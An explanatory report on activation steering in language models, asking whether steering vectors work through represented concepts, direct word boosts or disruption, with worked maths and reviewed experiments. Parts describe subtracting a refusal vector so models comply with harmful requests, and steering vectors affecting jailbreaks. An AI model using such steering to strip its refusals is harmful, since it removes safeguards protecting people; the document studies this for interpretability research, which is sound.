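# Does activation steering act through represented meaning or through injected words?

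## What is activation steering, and what are the rival explanations when it works?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or editing its prompt. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to its internal state and compares the resulting text with what the unaltered model writes. Researchers first used the technique to control models, for instance to make them less toxic or keep them on a topic. Those who study the models' internals soon began using it as evidence of what a model represents. If a vector labelled "honesty" makes a model more honest, they may infer that the model represents honesty internally and that its behaviour depends on that representation. Researchers now use the same reasoning to support claims about how a model represents the person it is talking to, including what that person wants.

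Suppose a researcher builds a vector, labels it "the user wants praise", and adds it to a chatbot's activations while the chatbot gives feedback on essays. The replies become warmer. The vector may have made the model represent the user as someone who wants praise. It may only have made words like "wonderful" more likely. Or it may have disrupted the model's computation, causing it to produce generic friendly text.

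### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that features in the early steering work) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, with normalisation left out, as

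$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer $L$, one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z = W_U h_L$. The unembedding has one row for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the stream. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts logits into probabilities:

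$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so a vector inserted at layer 15 stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector can affect the logits directly, through the unembedding, or indirectly, through what later layers compute from it.

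### Building and adding the vector

The most common recipe subtracts one average from another. For the praise vector, the researcher might collect 200 messages from users who evidently want praise and 200 from users who want hard criticism, with the same essays attached. The researcher runs the model on every message, records the residual stream at layer $\ell$ on the last token, and takes the difference of the two averages:

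$$v = \bar h_\ell^{\,+} - \bar h_\ell^{\,-}.$$

Here $\bar h_\ell^{\,+}$ is the average over the set of praise-seeking messages and $\bar h_\ell^{\,-}$ the average over the set of criticism-seeking ones. Whatever the sets have in common, such as the essays and the request for feedback, should cancel. What remains is whatever differs on average, which the researcher hopes is the user's wish. The result is a difference-of-means vector. To steer, the researcher runs the model on a fresh prompt and replaces the stream at layer $\ell$ with

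$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the dose. A positive dose pushes the stream towards "wants praise" and a negative dose pushes it away. The later layers then run as usual on the altered stream.

A dose is hard to interpret without knowing the vector's length. *From Stories to Features* (2026) therefore rescales each vector to length one and multiplies it by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so a dose of 1 adds a vector of that typical length. The layer also matters. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that the best layer differs from concept to concept, so a vector that fails at one layer may work at another. Their procedure is typical of current practice. They average 500 differences for each concept, then have a second language model score the steered text for the concept and for coherence,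 meaning whether the text is still fluent and sensible.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, using only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to make each vector. One of their vectors, "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt", resembles the invented example. They scaled it by 15 and added it to GPT-2-XL at layer 6. Given a prompt that opened with a death threat, the unaltered model went on to abuse the target, while the steered model called the target a "great actor". They published the most striking of three samples. Later that year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which later papers often cite as Rimsky et al. (2024), replaced the single pair with hundreds to average out noise. They also added the vector at every position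 after the user's prompt.

The results were uneven. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a dose of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer (the one showing a willingness to accept correction) from 0.57 to 0.83, and a dose of −1 lowered it to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy, the behaviour closest to giving praise on request, barely worked on the same kind of test. A positive dose lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

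### From a probe to a claim about use

An experiment like the praise one often starts with a probe, before any steering. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If a probe at layer 15 distinguishes praise-seekers from criticism-seekers nine times out of ten, the information is present there in some form. This is unsurprising, since the residual stream holds much more than the model needs to predict the next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier probes that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, facts about the world and the truthfulness of statements.

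However, finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. It may detect something that merely accompanies the property. For example, people who want praise might tend to write "I'm so proud of this", and the probe might be detecting pride instead of the desire for praise. A flexible enough probe can even score well on noise, so careful studies also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and report the gap between the two scores. The hardest problem to resolve is that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A better probe can't settle whether later layers use it, because a probe changes nothing in the model.

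Steering does change something, and so researchers expected it to fill the gap. Barez and colleagues call it a "causality test for probes". Turner and colleagues had already made the stronger claim in 2023 that the success of their method shows that models *use* information about the steered feature, though they limited the causal claim to the contexts they had examined. Applied to the invented case, the argument runs as follows:

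1. A probe reads the user's wish for praise from the residual stream.
2. A vector with that label, added to the stream, makes replies warmer.
3. Therefore the model's representation of the user's wish drives the warmth of its replies.

Step 3 follows from step 2 only if we assume that the vector changed the model's representation of the user's wish and that this change made the replies warmer. The experiment records only the added vector and the model's text, so it doesn't show whether either happened. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identifies the same assumption in work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

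The label comes from the researcher's description of the example texts, but the vector contains every average difference between those texts, including any vocabulary, tone or punctuation that accompanied the wish for praise. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) warn in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that even when a model represents a concept as a direction, the direction a researcher estimates from a finite set of texts may also carry other factors that happened to occur with the concept.

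### Three explanations for a warmer reply

The representational explanation is that steering changes an internal state that represents the labelled goal or belief, and later computation uses that state. For example, the residual stream would represent the user as hoping for praise, and later layers would use that representation. Everything in the reply that depends on the user's wishes would then shift, such as which strengths it mentions, how it phrases a fault and what mark it gives.

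Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, have put a version of this view into mathematics. They treat the model as weighing a concept $c$ against its opposite $c'$ in the light of a prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

Examples in the prompt change the last term by supplying evidence, while steering changes the term before it, the model's prior belief in the concept. When fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, this account predicted held-out behaviour on five sets of persona questions with an average correlation of 0.98. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a vector that simply favoured "Yes" would not have increased agreement with the persona overall. This supports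 the belief reading. But a close fit to behaviour does not locate the belief inside the network, and Bigelow and colleagues concede that it is unclear precisely why steering works.

The lexical explanation is that steering works by making particular words or answer symbols more probable, which requires no representation of the user. If "proud" and "wonderful" are frequent in the praise-seeking messages, the subtraction may preserve them, and adding the vector may raise their logits. A reply full of "wonderful" would then score high for warmth. Effects on single words can be large. When Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings, the word "bride" became about five times as probable on average across a sample of web text. That isn't a problem for a vector meant to bring up weddings, but it is for a claim about a user's goal, because a high warmth score could come from either a represented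 wish for praise or a tendency to use praise words.

The disruption explanation is that steering works by disturbing the model's computation, regardless of what the vector represents. For example, the chatbot might fail to identify the essay's faults and produce pleasantries instead. This explanation is worth taking seriously because steering vectors can be very large. Turner and colleagues calculated that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, at the strength where it worked, was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream it was added to and made up around 90% of the sum. Size alone doesn't prove damage, but Panickssery and colleagues found that greater steering strengths degraded the text, so they limited the range they used.

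For the praise vector, the explanations predict the following.

| Test | Representational | Lexical | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording: rebuild the vector from texts that express the same wish in other words | Replies still become warmer | The boost moves to the words of the new texts | Replies change about as much as before |
| Replies that need none of the usual praise words, such as a mark out of ten | Marks rise | Marks stay where they were | Marks become erratic |
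| Random vector of the same length, added in the same place | No consistent warming | No consistent warming | Similar warming |
| Unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic | Little change | Little change, unless the answers include the boosted words | More errors and less coherence |

The new wording has to go into the example texts. Rewording only the user's prompt is a weak check, since a constant boost to "wonderful" operates whatever the user typed. The mark out of ten can also mislead, since the vector might favour "10/10" if some of the example texts contained it. The random vector, known as a norm-matched random control, can provide evidence for or against disruption, but it can't separate the representational and lexical explanations because both predict the same result.

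Researchers often test steered models on unrelated tasks to check for off-target effects, which are changes in something other than the labelled property. Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the average probability of the correct answer stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, against 0.63 without steering. This is evidence against gross disruption at those steering strengths, but it hardly tests the lexical explanation. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows why. It describes a small Llama model that could not recognise contradictions and answered "entailment" to every question. Adding a steering vector only on the questions the model had been failing raised its accuracy there to 100%, which looked like a repair of its reasoning. But adding the same vector on rules the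 model had already mastered lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector was pushing the label "contradiction" regardless of the question. A trivia test would have missed this problem because its questions never call for that label.

The equivalent check for the praise vector is a task in which praise words are available but often wrong, such as sorting restaurant reviews into "wonderful" and "terrible". A user's hope for praise of an essay is irrelevant to this task, so if the steered model starts to call bad restaurants wonderful, that supports the lexical explanation.

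All three explanations can hold in one experiment. For example, the praise vector might raise warmth, scored out of ten, from 4 to 8 and essay marks by half a point, while random vectors of the same length raise warmth from 4 to 5. Disruption would then probably account for some of the warming, and the higher marks would suggest that the vector does more than supply praise words. Disruption may become the main cause as the dose grows. The three contributions may not sum to the total effect, because later layers do not respond to an added vector in proportion to its size.

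None of these tests would reveal that a vector changes a different concept from the one on its label. Suppose a vector labeled "the user wants praise" makes the assistant's persona more cheerful and leaves the representation of the user unchanged. Replies would still become warmer, marks would rise, reworded texts would give the same result and random vectors would do nothing. Such mix-ups are a realistic worry. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) presents evidence that a single steering vector often combines several concepts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites a case in which vectors for different properties all affected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) because they overlapped with the direction for refusal. To support a claim about the user's goal, an experiment has to separate "the user wants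 praise" from "the assistant is cheerful", because both can produce equally warm replies.

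## How can an added vector raise the probability of particular words directly?

A vector added after the last layer has only the unembedding ahead of it. The logits $W_U h$ become $W_U h + \alpha W_U v$, so the logit of each token $t$ changes by $\alpha$ times the dot product of its row $w_t$ with $v$. The softmax turns that addition into a multiplication:

$$p'_t = \frac{p_t\, e^{\alpha\, w_t \cdot v}}{\sum_s p_s\, e^{\alpha\, w_s \cdot v}}.$$

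*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same exponential reweighting for a simplified model in which the vector goes straight to the logits. Suppose the praise vector has a dot product of 2 with the row for "wonderful" and close to 0 with most other rows. A dose of 1 then multiplies the odds of "wonderful" by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and a dose of 2 multiplies them by about 55. If the model would have written "wonderful" once in a thousand tokens without steering, it writes it about seven times at a dose of 1. The boost applies at every token, so a 200-token reply that would probably not have contained "wonderful" now contains it once or twice.

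### Two paths to the logits

Researchers usually add the vector earlier, with many layers still to run. *The Depth of Deception Steering* (Gupta, 2026) and a companion manuscript, *Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026), separate what such a vector does by itself from what the later layers do with it.

Each layer adds some output to the stream. If the stream changes by a small amount $v$, that output changes by roughly $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives. The change therefore leaves the layer as $v + Jv$. After a second layer it has become

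$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1)v = v + (J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1)v.$$

However many layers follow, one term is always $v$ itself, unaltered. If $M$ stands for the sum of all the other terms, the change in the logits is

$$\Delta z \approx \underbrace{W_U v}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{W_U M v}_{\text{indirect path}}.$$

This is a first-order approximation, with an error that grows roughly as the square of the vector's length.

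The direct path exists only at the token position whose stream produces the next word. A vector added at an earlier position can reach that stream only through attention, which is part of the indirect path. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at every position after the user's prompt, so those vectors had a direct path to every word of the reply.

### The final normalisation

Most current models rescale the residual stream just before the unembedding. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the stream by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. For a small vector, this step acts as the matrix

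$$N = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{h_L h_L^\top}{\lVert h_L \rVert^2}\right),$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. From right to left, the matrix removes the part of $v$ that points along the stream, applies the gains, and divides by the stream's size. The first step makes sense because lengthening a vector has no effect if the model is about to rescale it. The correction replaces $W_U$ with $W_U N$ in both terms of the split.

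The gains alone can matter a good deal. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the raw unembedding rows of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with the same rows scaled by the gains. The cosine similarity was 0.81, an angle of about 36 degrees, so a researcher who measures the direct path in this model with raw rows is using noticeably wrong directions.

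### Every vector favours some words

In ordinary models, every nonzero steering vector directly affects at least one word, so no vector can be chosen whose effects must all come from later computation. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ of Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each, and those rows span all 4,096 dimensions (the matrix has full column rank). If $W_U v = 0$, then $v$ is at right angles to every row, and so to every combination of rows. Because the rows span the whole space, $v$ is itself one of those combinations, so it is at right angles to itself and must have length zero.

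Normalisation cancels an added vector's direct effect on word probabilities only in special cases. A vector parallel to the final stream has no direct effect, but the stream points in a different direction for each prompt, so no fixed steering vector can stay parallel to it. Older models such as GPT-2 also subtract the average of the coordinates, which removes any vector that adds the same number to every coordinate. Such a vector has no indirect effect either, because the later layers make the same subtraction.

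A researcher can therefore list the words that any steering vector promotes, even a random one. Finding "wonderful" on the praise vector's list means little until the researcher measures how large the boost is and how much of the steering effect it explains.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used difference-of-means vectors for 24 concepts with one-token answers. Billa computed each vector's direct boost to the target word and compared it with the rise in that word's probability under steering. The correlation was 0.73 to 0.84 across three models. In a demonstration on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 led the model to place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 had no effect.

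These results show that the direct path can be strong, but the tests favoured it. The score was the probability of a single word, so it could detect only a boost to that word. Billa's explanation of the correlation also leaves out $M$, because it treats the stream as if it went straight from the steered layer to the unembedding.

### Taking a set of words out of the vector

If a vector cannot be invisible to every word, it can still be invisible to a chosen few. Gupta's remedy starts with a set $T$ of telling words. For deception these might be "lie", "trick", "true" and "honest"; for the praise vector, "great", "wonderful", "flaw" and "weak". For a single word with row $w$, the projection subtracts the part of $v$ that lies along $w$:

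$$v_\perp = v - \frac{w \cdot v}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

With several words, the rows are not orthogonal, so subtracting the component along each one in turn would not work. Gupta instead stacks the normalisation-corrected rows into a matrix $A$ and removes everything in their span, $v_\perp = v - A^{+}Av$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. The result is the closest vector to $v$ that has no direct effect on any word in $T$. A milder version removes only the component along the difference between the average row of the honest words and the average row of the deceptive ones. The vector can then still raise or lower individual words directly, but not the average of one group relative to the other.

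The researcher steers once with $v$ and once with $v_\perp$, and measures the change in some score, such as warmth, from the unsteered model. The surviving fraction is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{effect of } v_\perp}{\text{effect of } v}.$$

In a three-dimensional example that ignores normalisation, let the row for "great" be $(2,0,0)$ and the row for "flaw" be $(0,1,0)$. The steering vector is $v = (1,0,2)$, and the later layers map $(x,y,z)$ to $(0.5z,0,0)$. The direct path adds $(2,0,0)\cdot(1,0,2) = 2$ to the logit of "great". The later layers turn $v$ into $Mv = (1,0,0)$, which adds another 2. Removing the components of $v$ along both rows leaves $(0,0,2)$, which has no direct effect on either word, but the later layers still turn it into $(1,0,0)$ and so add 2 to the logit of "great".

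| Boost to "great" | Direct path | Indirect path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector $(1,0,2)$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Projected vector $(0,0,2)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

So $\rho = 2/4 = 0.5$. Neither vector changes the logit of "flaw".

Gupta argues that if steering works only by directly boosting a small vocabulary, $\rho$ should be close to 0 once $T$ covers that vocabulary, and the effect should not carry over to other languages or registers. If steering works mainly through later layers, $\rho$ should lie between 0.5 and 1, barely change with the choice of $T$, and survive paraphrase and translation. Gupta expects real values of $\rho$ to fall between these two predictions.

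The two manuscripts, both from June 2026, contain the formalism and these predictions but no measurements. The idea was not entirely new, as Gupta credits a 2024 code repository by Hugh van Deventer with a related test. That test uses sentiment as its example and Gemma-2-9b as its model, but Gupta cites no results from it.

### What the surviving fraction leaves open

Small changes to the example show why we can't safely treat $\rho$ as the share of steering that is "about meaning".

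Suppose first that the later layers send $(x,y,z)$ to $(x,0,0)$ instead. The full vector still adds 2 to "great" directly and 2 indirectly, so half of its effect is indirect, as before. But the projection removes the coordinate that the later layers use, so the projected vector adds nothing and $\rho$ falls to 0. A low $\rho$ can therefore occur even with a substantial indirect effect, when later layers also use the part of the vector aligned with the words.

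With the original layers, a third word, "superb", could have the row $(0,0,1)$ and lie outside $T$. The projected vector adds 2 to its logit directly, so if the warmth score counts "superb", some of the surviving effect is a direct boost to a praise word. Gupta acknowledges this gap and proposes measuring the direct boost to words outside $T$. Enlarging $T$ helps only up to a point, since each new independent row removes another dimension. In Llama 2 7B, 4,096 independent rows would reduce the vector to zero, and $\rho$ would be 0 whatever the vector represented. To interpret a fall in $\rho$ as $T$ grows, the researcher therefore needs to compare it with the effect of removing the same number of unrelated words.

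A high $\rho$ is also ambiguous, because the indirect path can itself end in word promotion. In the example, the later layers use the third coordinate only to raise "great". That coordinate might represent a user who wants praise, or it might be an instruction to write "great", stored in a form that the unembedding cannot yet use. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, found something similar in real models. One steering vector for Gemma 2 2B and another for Llama 3.2 3B gave no interpretable words when multiplied by the unembedding, but the contributions those vectors made through individual attention heads did give meaningful words. In *Liar, Liar*, Gupta accepts that claims about an upstream representation need separate evidence, including evidence that identifies the circuits that use the indirect contribution.

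Even with the same model and vectors, $\rho$ also depends on whether the score is a logit or a probability and, for probabilities, on where the word starts. The example used logits. If "great" and "flaw" are the only two possible words and each starts at 50%, the full vector raises the probability of "great" to 98% and the projected vector raises it to 88%, so $\rho$ is 0.79. If "great" starts at 0.7%, the two vectors raise it to 27% and 5%, so $\rho$ is 0.16.

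Large doses cause a different problem. As long as the first-order approximation holds and the score changes in proportion to the logits, doubling the dose doubles both effects and leaves $\rho$ unchanged. But Turner and colleagues used a vector nearly ten times as long as the stream they added it to. If a vector that long reached the final normalisation at right angles to the stream, the rescaling would shrink the model's original content to about a tenth of its former size, and every logit difference the prompt had supported would shrink with it. The division into direct and indirect paths would then no longer describe the change. A $\rho$ that varies with the dose is a sign that this has happened.

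### A measurement on tool choice

Wu and colleagues ran nearly the same test, without Gupta's statistic, on how models choose tools, the outside programs that a model can call to check the weather or play music. For each of the 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools, they built a difference-of-means vector from two requests per tool. They added 0.7 times that vector at the last token of the prompt while the model handled a third request, and counted how often the model called the target tool instead of the one the request needed.

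They then removed from the vector the directions of the unembedding rows for the first token of all fifteen tool names, corrected for the gains, and restored the vector's original length. In Gupta's terms, $T$ was the set of those first tokens. The unsteered models almost never called the target tool, so dividing the counts gives a good estimate of $\rho$.

| Model | Middle layer: full vector | Middle layer: names removed | $\rho$ | Last layer: full vector | Last layer: names removed | $\rho$ |
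|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 | 1.00 | 120 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 122 | 112 | 0.92 | 148 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 0.96 | 126 | 0 | 0.00 |

The last-layer results are mathematically necessary. No layers follow, so $M$ is zero and removing the direct path removes the vector's whole effect. The results also confirm that the projection removes the direct path.

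At the middle layers, between 52% and 69% of the way through the networks, almost all of the effect survived. Words outside $T$ cannot explain this, since a call counted only if it named the target tool, and $T$ contained the first token of every name. Wu and colleagues also added a vector of the same length that pointed straight along the target name's row, which is the most efficient way to raise that logit directly. At the middle layers it switched only 2, 45 and 6 calls in the three models. The tool vectors were nearly at right angles to the name directions at those layers, so a direct boost to the name could account for very little of their effect. This limits how far Billa's findings generalise, because a vector can work without lining up with the output words, provided later layers can convert it.

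Wu and colleagues chose each middle layer because the tool vector outperformed the name direction by the most there, so these are favourable values of $\rho$. The advantage shrank at later layers. The outcome was also a word, the tool's name, so the later layers may have used either a representation of what the request needed or a plan to write a particular name. In a further experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's internal states on two requests. Copying only the part of it along the steering vector had 30 to 84% of the effect of copying the whole difference. The vector therefore overlaps with a difference that affects the unsteered model's output, but the experiment doesn't show what that difference represents.

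*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) applied the projection to a vector for making analogies. At doses above 2, the model often began repeating the word "Imagine". The direction of that word's unembedding row accounted for about 10% of the vector's length in Gemma and 8% in Llama. With the troublesome words projected out, the vector still produced analogies and the looping stopped. The paper also argues that the vector is mostly semantic because the projection shortened it by only 1 to 5%. This argument is weak, because a component that adds little to a vector's length can produce nearly all of its effect. At the last layer of the tool-choice models, the direction separating two tools' names had a cosine of only 0.13 to 0.25 with the steering vector, yet removing that direction cut the number of tool pairs switched from at least 119 of 210 to at most 3.

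### Why a concept's vector should raise the concept's words

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives grounds for questioning whether a direct boost to praise words is a rival to the representational explanation, as this report has treated it so far. In the paper's framework, a concept such as male-to-female has one direction for words and another for contexts. The difference between the unembedding rows for "queen" and "king" should point the same way as the difference between those for "woman" and "man", and this shared direction is the word direction, $g$. The context direction, $c$, runs from the model's final state after "He is the monarch of England," to its final state after "She is the monarch of England,". By definition, moving along $c$ makes the concept more likely without changing unrelated concepts, such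 as whether the text is in French.

The difference between the logits of "queen" and "king" is the dot product of the model's final state with the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix, which lies along $g$. Moving the state along $c$ can therefore favour "queen" over "king" only if $c \cdot g > 0$. Park and colleagues prove that this inequality holds for every word pair that expresses the concept, so the concept's vector must favour the concept's words. They also prove that $c$ has a dot product of zero with the word directions of unrelated concepts.

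They also show how to calculate one direction from the other by multiplying $g$ by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. In LLaMA-2 7B, they used this method to build a male-to-female vector from word pairs alone, then added it to the final state after "Long live the". As they increased the vector's strength, "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The relative probabilities of "King" and "king" did not change, as the theory predicts for words that differ only in capitalisation.

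At the output, then, the lexical and representational explanations describe the same change. Projecting a vector off $g$ makes its dot product with $g$ zero, and by Park and colleagues' criterion what remains is no longer a vector for the concept. A genuine concept vector should therefore produce a last-layer $\rho$ of 0, as the tool vectors do. Likewise, a direct boost to "wonderful" does not show that the praise vector fails to represent praise.

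The reply removes an objection to the representational explanation but provides no evidence for it. It is also limited to the last layer, which is where the theory's context vector comes from, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes explicit. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes some of their supporting evidence, challenging the significance of the right angles they observed between unrelated concepts. The step from $c$ to $g$ does not depend on those observations, because it follows from the definitions.

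Park and colleagues' theory fits a user's wish for praise less well than it fits royal titles. They assume that one can tell the value of a concept from the word the model produces, as "queen" indicates female and "king" indicates male. "Wonderful" indicates that the reply is favourable, but not whether the user wanted praise. The theory can be used to predict how a vector for favourable language should change the probability of "wonderful", but it has no word pair that would distinguish a user who wants praise from an essay that deserves it.

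## Which route through the network do steering vectors take?

A vector added partway through the network can affect the output through both the direct and the indirect path, and it takes an experiment to find out which one matters. Researchers have traced the route for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, switch refusal on or off, or set a simple task such as naming capitals. Vectors added near the output behave largely as word biases, while those added earlier depend more on what attention copies and what the feed-forward blocks compute from it.

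### One word at the start of a solution

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer mathematics model, and of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They froze the model's weights and used reinforcement learning to adjust only the vector, rewarding correct final answers. They then averaged each model's accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

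With randomly sampled answers, the unsteered Qwen model scored 14.3%. Adding vectors to every layer at once raised the score to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% from full retraining. The best single vectors, from the middle layers, reached about 40%. The last-layer vector reached 29.4%, more than half of the full gain, although no later layer processes it.

That vector pointed mainly towards the word "To". Its cosine similarity with the unembedding row for "To" was 0.37, and no other token exceeded 0.16. The vector raised the word's probability most at the start of the solution. Sinii and colleagues therefore removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead. Accuracy with sampling rose from 14.3% to 25.5%. When the model always chose its most probable token, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 35.5%, compared with 38.7% for the vector. In both cases, adding the word recovered about three quarters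 of the vector's gain. Presumably the word helps because the model continues the text it is given, and a text that opens with "To find the area" usually goes on to work through the problem.

This makes the lexical explanation harder to rule out than it first appeared. Boosting one opening word can change everything that follows, including words the vector does not favour. If the praise vector only made "Wonderful" more likely as the first word of the feedback, the model might then write a warmer reply and award a higher mark because these fit that opening. Higher marks would therefore no longer count against the lexical explanation. The same check can test this, by starting the unsteered model's reply with "Wonderful" and measuring how much of the warmth and the rise in marks follows from that alone.

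The Llama results were weaker. The last-layer vector was slightly aligned with "final" and "Step" (cosines of 0.12 and 0.11). The vector raised sampled accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%, and "Step" alone raised it to 13.4%, a little over half of that gain. When the model always chose its most probable token, the vector barely improved accuracy.

### One layer earlier

A vector added one layer earlier still has to pass through a block of attention and an MLP. Attention consists of many heads, and each head does two jobs. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which tokens the head attends to. Its OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from them. With normalisation, position encoding and a scaling constant left out, the head's output at position $i$ is

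$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV} h_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j\right).$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to 1. If steering adds the same $v$ at every position, the copied part becomes

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}(h_j + v) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV} h_j + W_{OV} v.$$

The head therefore adds the same extra vector, $W_{OV}v$, wherever it attends.

Sinii and colleagues inserted Qwen's penultimate-layer vector at different points in the final block. Adding it after the whole block, which left only the direct path to the unembedding, kept part of the accuracy gain. Adding it between attention and the MLP kept more than half. Feeding it into any single query or key matrix did little, but feeding it into one of the four value matrices restored the full effect. By the equation above, that matrix passes a fixed vector on to the MLP, whatever the attention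 pattern. A new vector trained at the MLP's input did just as well. The penultimate-layer vector therefore acts both directly on the unembedding and through the MLP.

The vector's visible effects were still preferences among words, such as "To" at the start of paragraphs, "calculations" over "solution", and the symbols that start a code comment. In Llama, no single head or matrix accounted for the gain, though a vector trained after attention again matched the original.

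The middle-layer vectors worked best but remain the least understood. In Qwen, vectors trained at earlier layers do not simply turn into the last-layer "To" vector. Sinii and colleagues compared the shift each one produced at the last layer with the vector trained there, and the cosine similarities were between 0.07 and 0.24.

### What attention copies from a refusal vector

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha studied vectors added in the middle of the network, where researchers more often steer. For each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B), they built a difference-of-means vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding the vector at every position should make the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it should make the model comply with harmful ones. Both worked well. In Gemma, adding the vector raised refusals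 of harmless requests from 1% to 100%, and subtracting it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 80%.

They then blocked one route at a time. To freeze the QK circuits, they ran the model without steering before each new token, stored its attention weights, and forced the steered model to use them. Steering could then change what content the model copied, but not which tokens it attended to. The table shows how much steering success fell, averaged over the three models and both kinds of request.

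| What the intervention blocked | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights (QK) | 8.83 |
| All changes to the copied values (OV) | 64.00 |
| Only the vector's own contribution to the copied values | 47.00 |
| Only the vector's own contribution to the MLPs' input | 45.17 |

The losses add up to more than 100 because the second row includes the third, and because later MLPs take what attention copies as input.

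Part of the small QK loss may follow from adding the vector at every position. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ becomes

$$(h_i+v)^\top W_{QK}(h_j+v) = h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j + v^\top W_{QK} h_j + (h_i+v)^\top W_{QK} v.$$

The last term is the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels it, which removes one of the two ways $v$ could redirect attention. In real models, normalisation and position encoding make the cancellation incomplete. The cancellation does not occur when the vector is added at a single token, so the 8.83-point loss may not carry over to experiments that steer only the last token of the prompt.

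What the heads copied was sometimes easier to interpret than the vector itself. One Gemma vector, which Cheng and colleagues trained rather than computed as an average, gave fragments such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps" when multiplied by the unembedding. From the same vector, a head in layer 16 produced "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and one in layer 23 produced "wouldn", "don" and "isn". Cheng and colleagues picked these words from each head's top 20. The full lists are noisier. A head in layer 17 that produced "never" and "malignant" also produced "ciudad" and "riffe".

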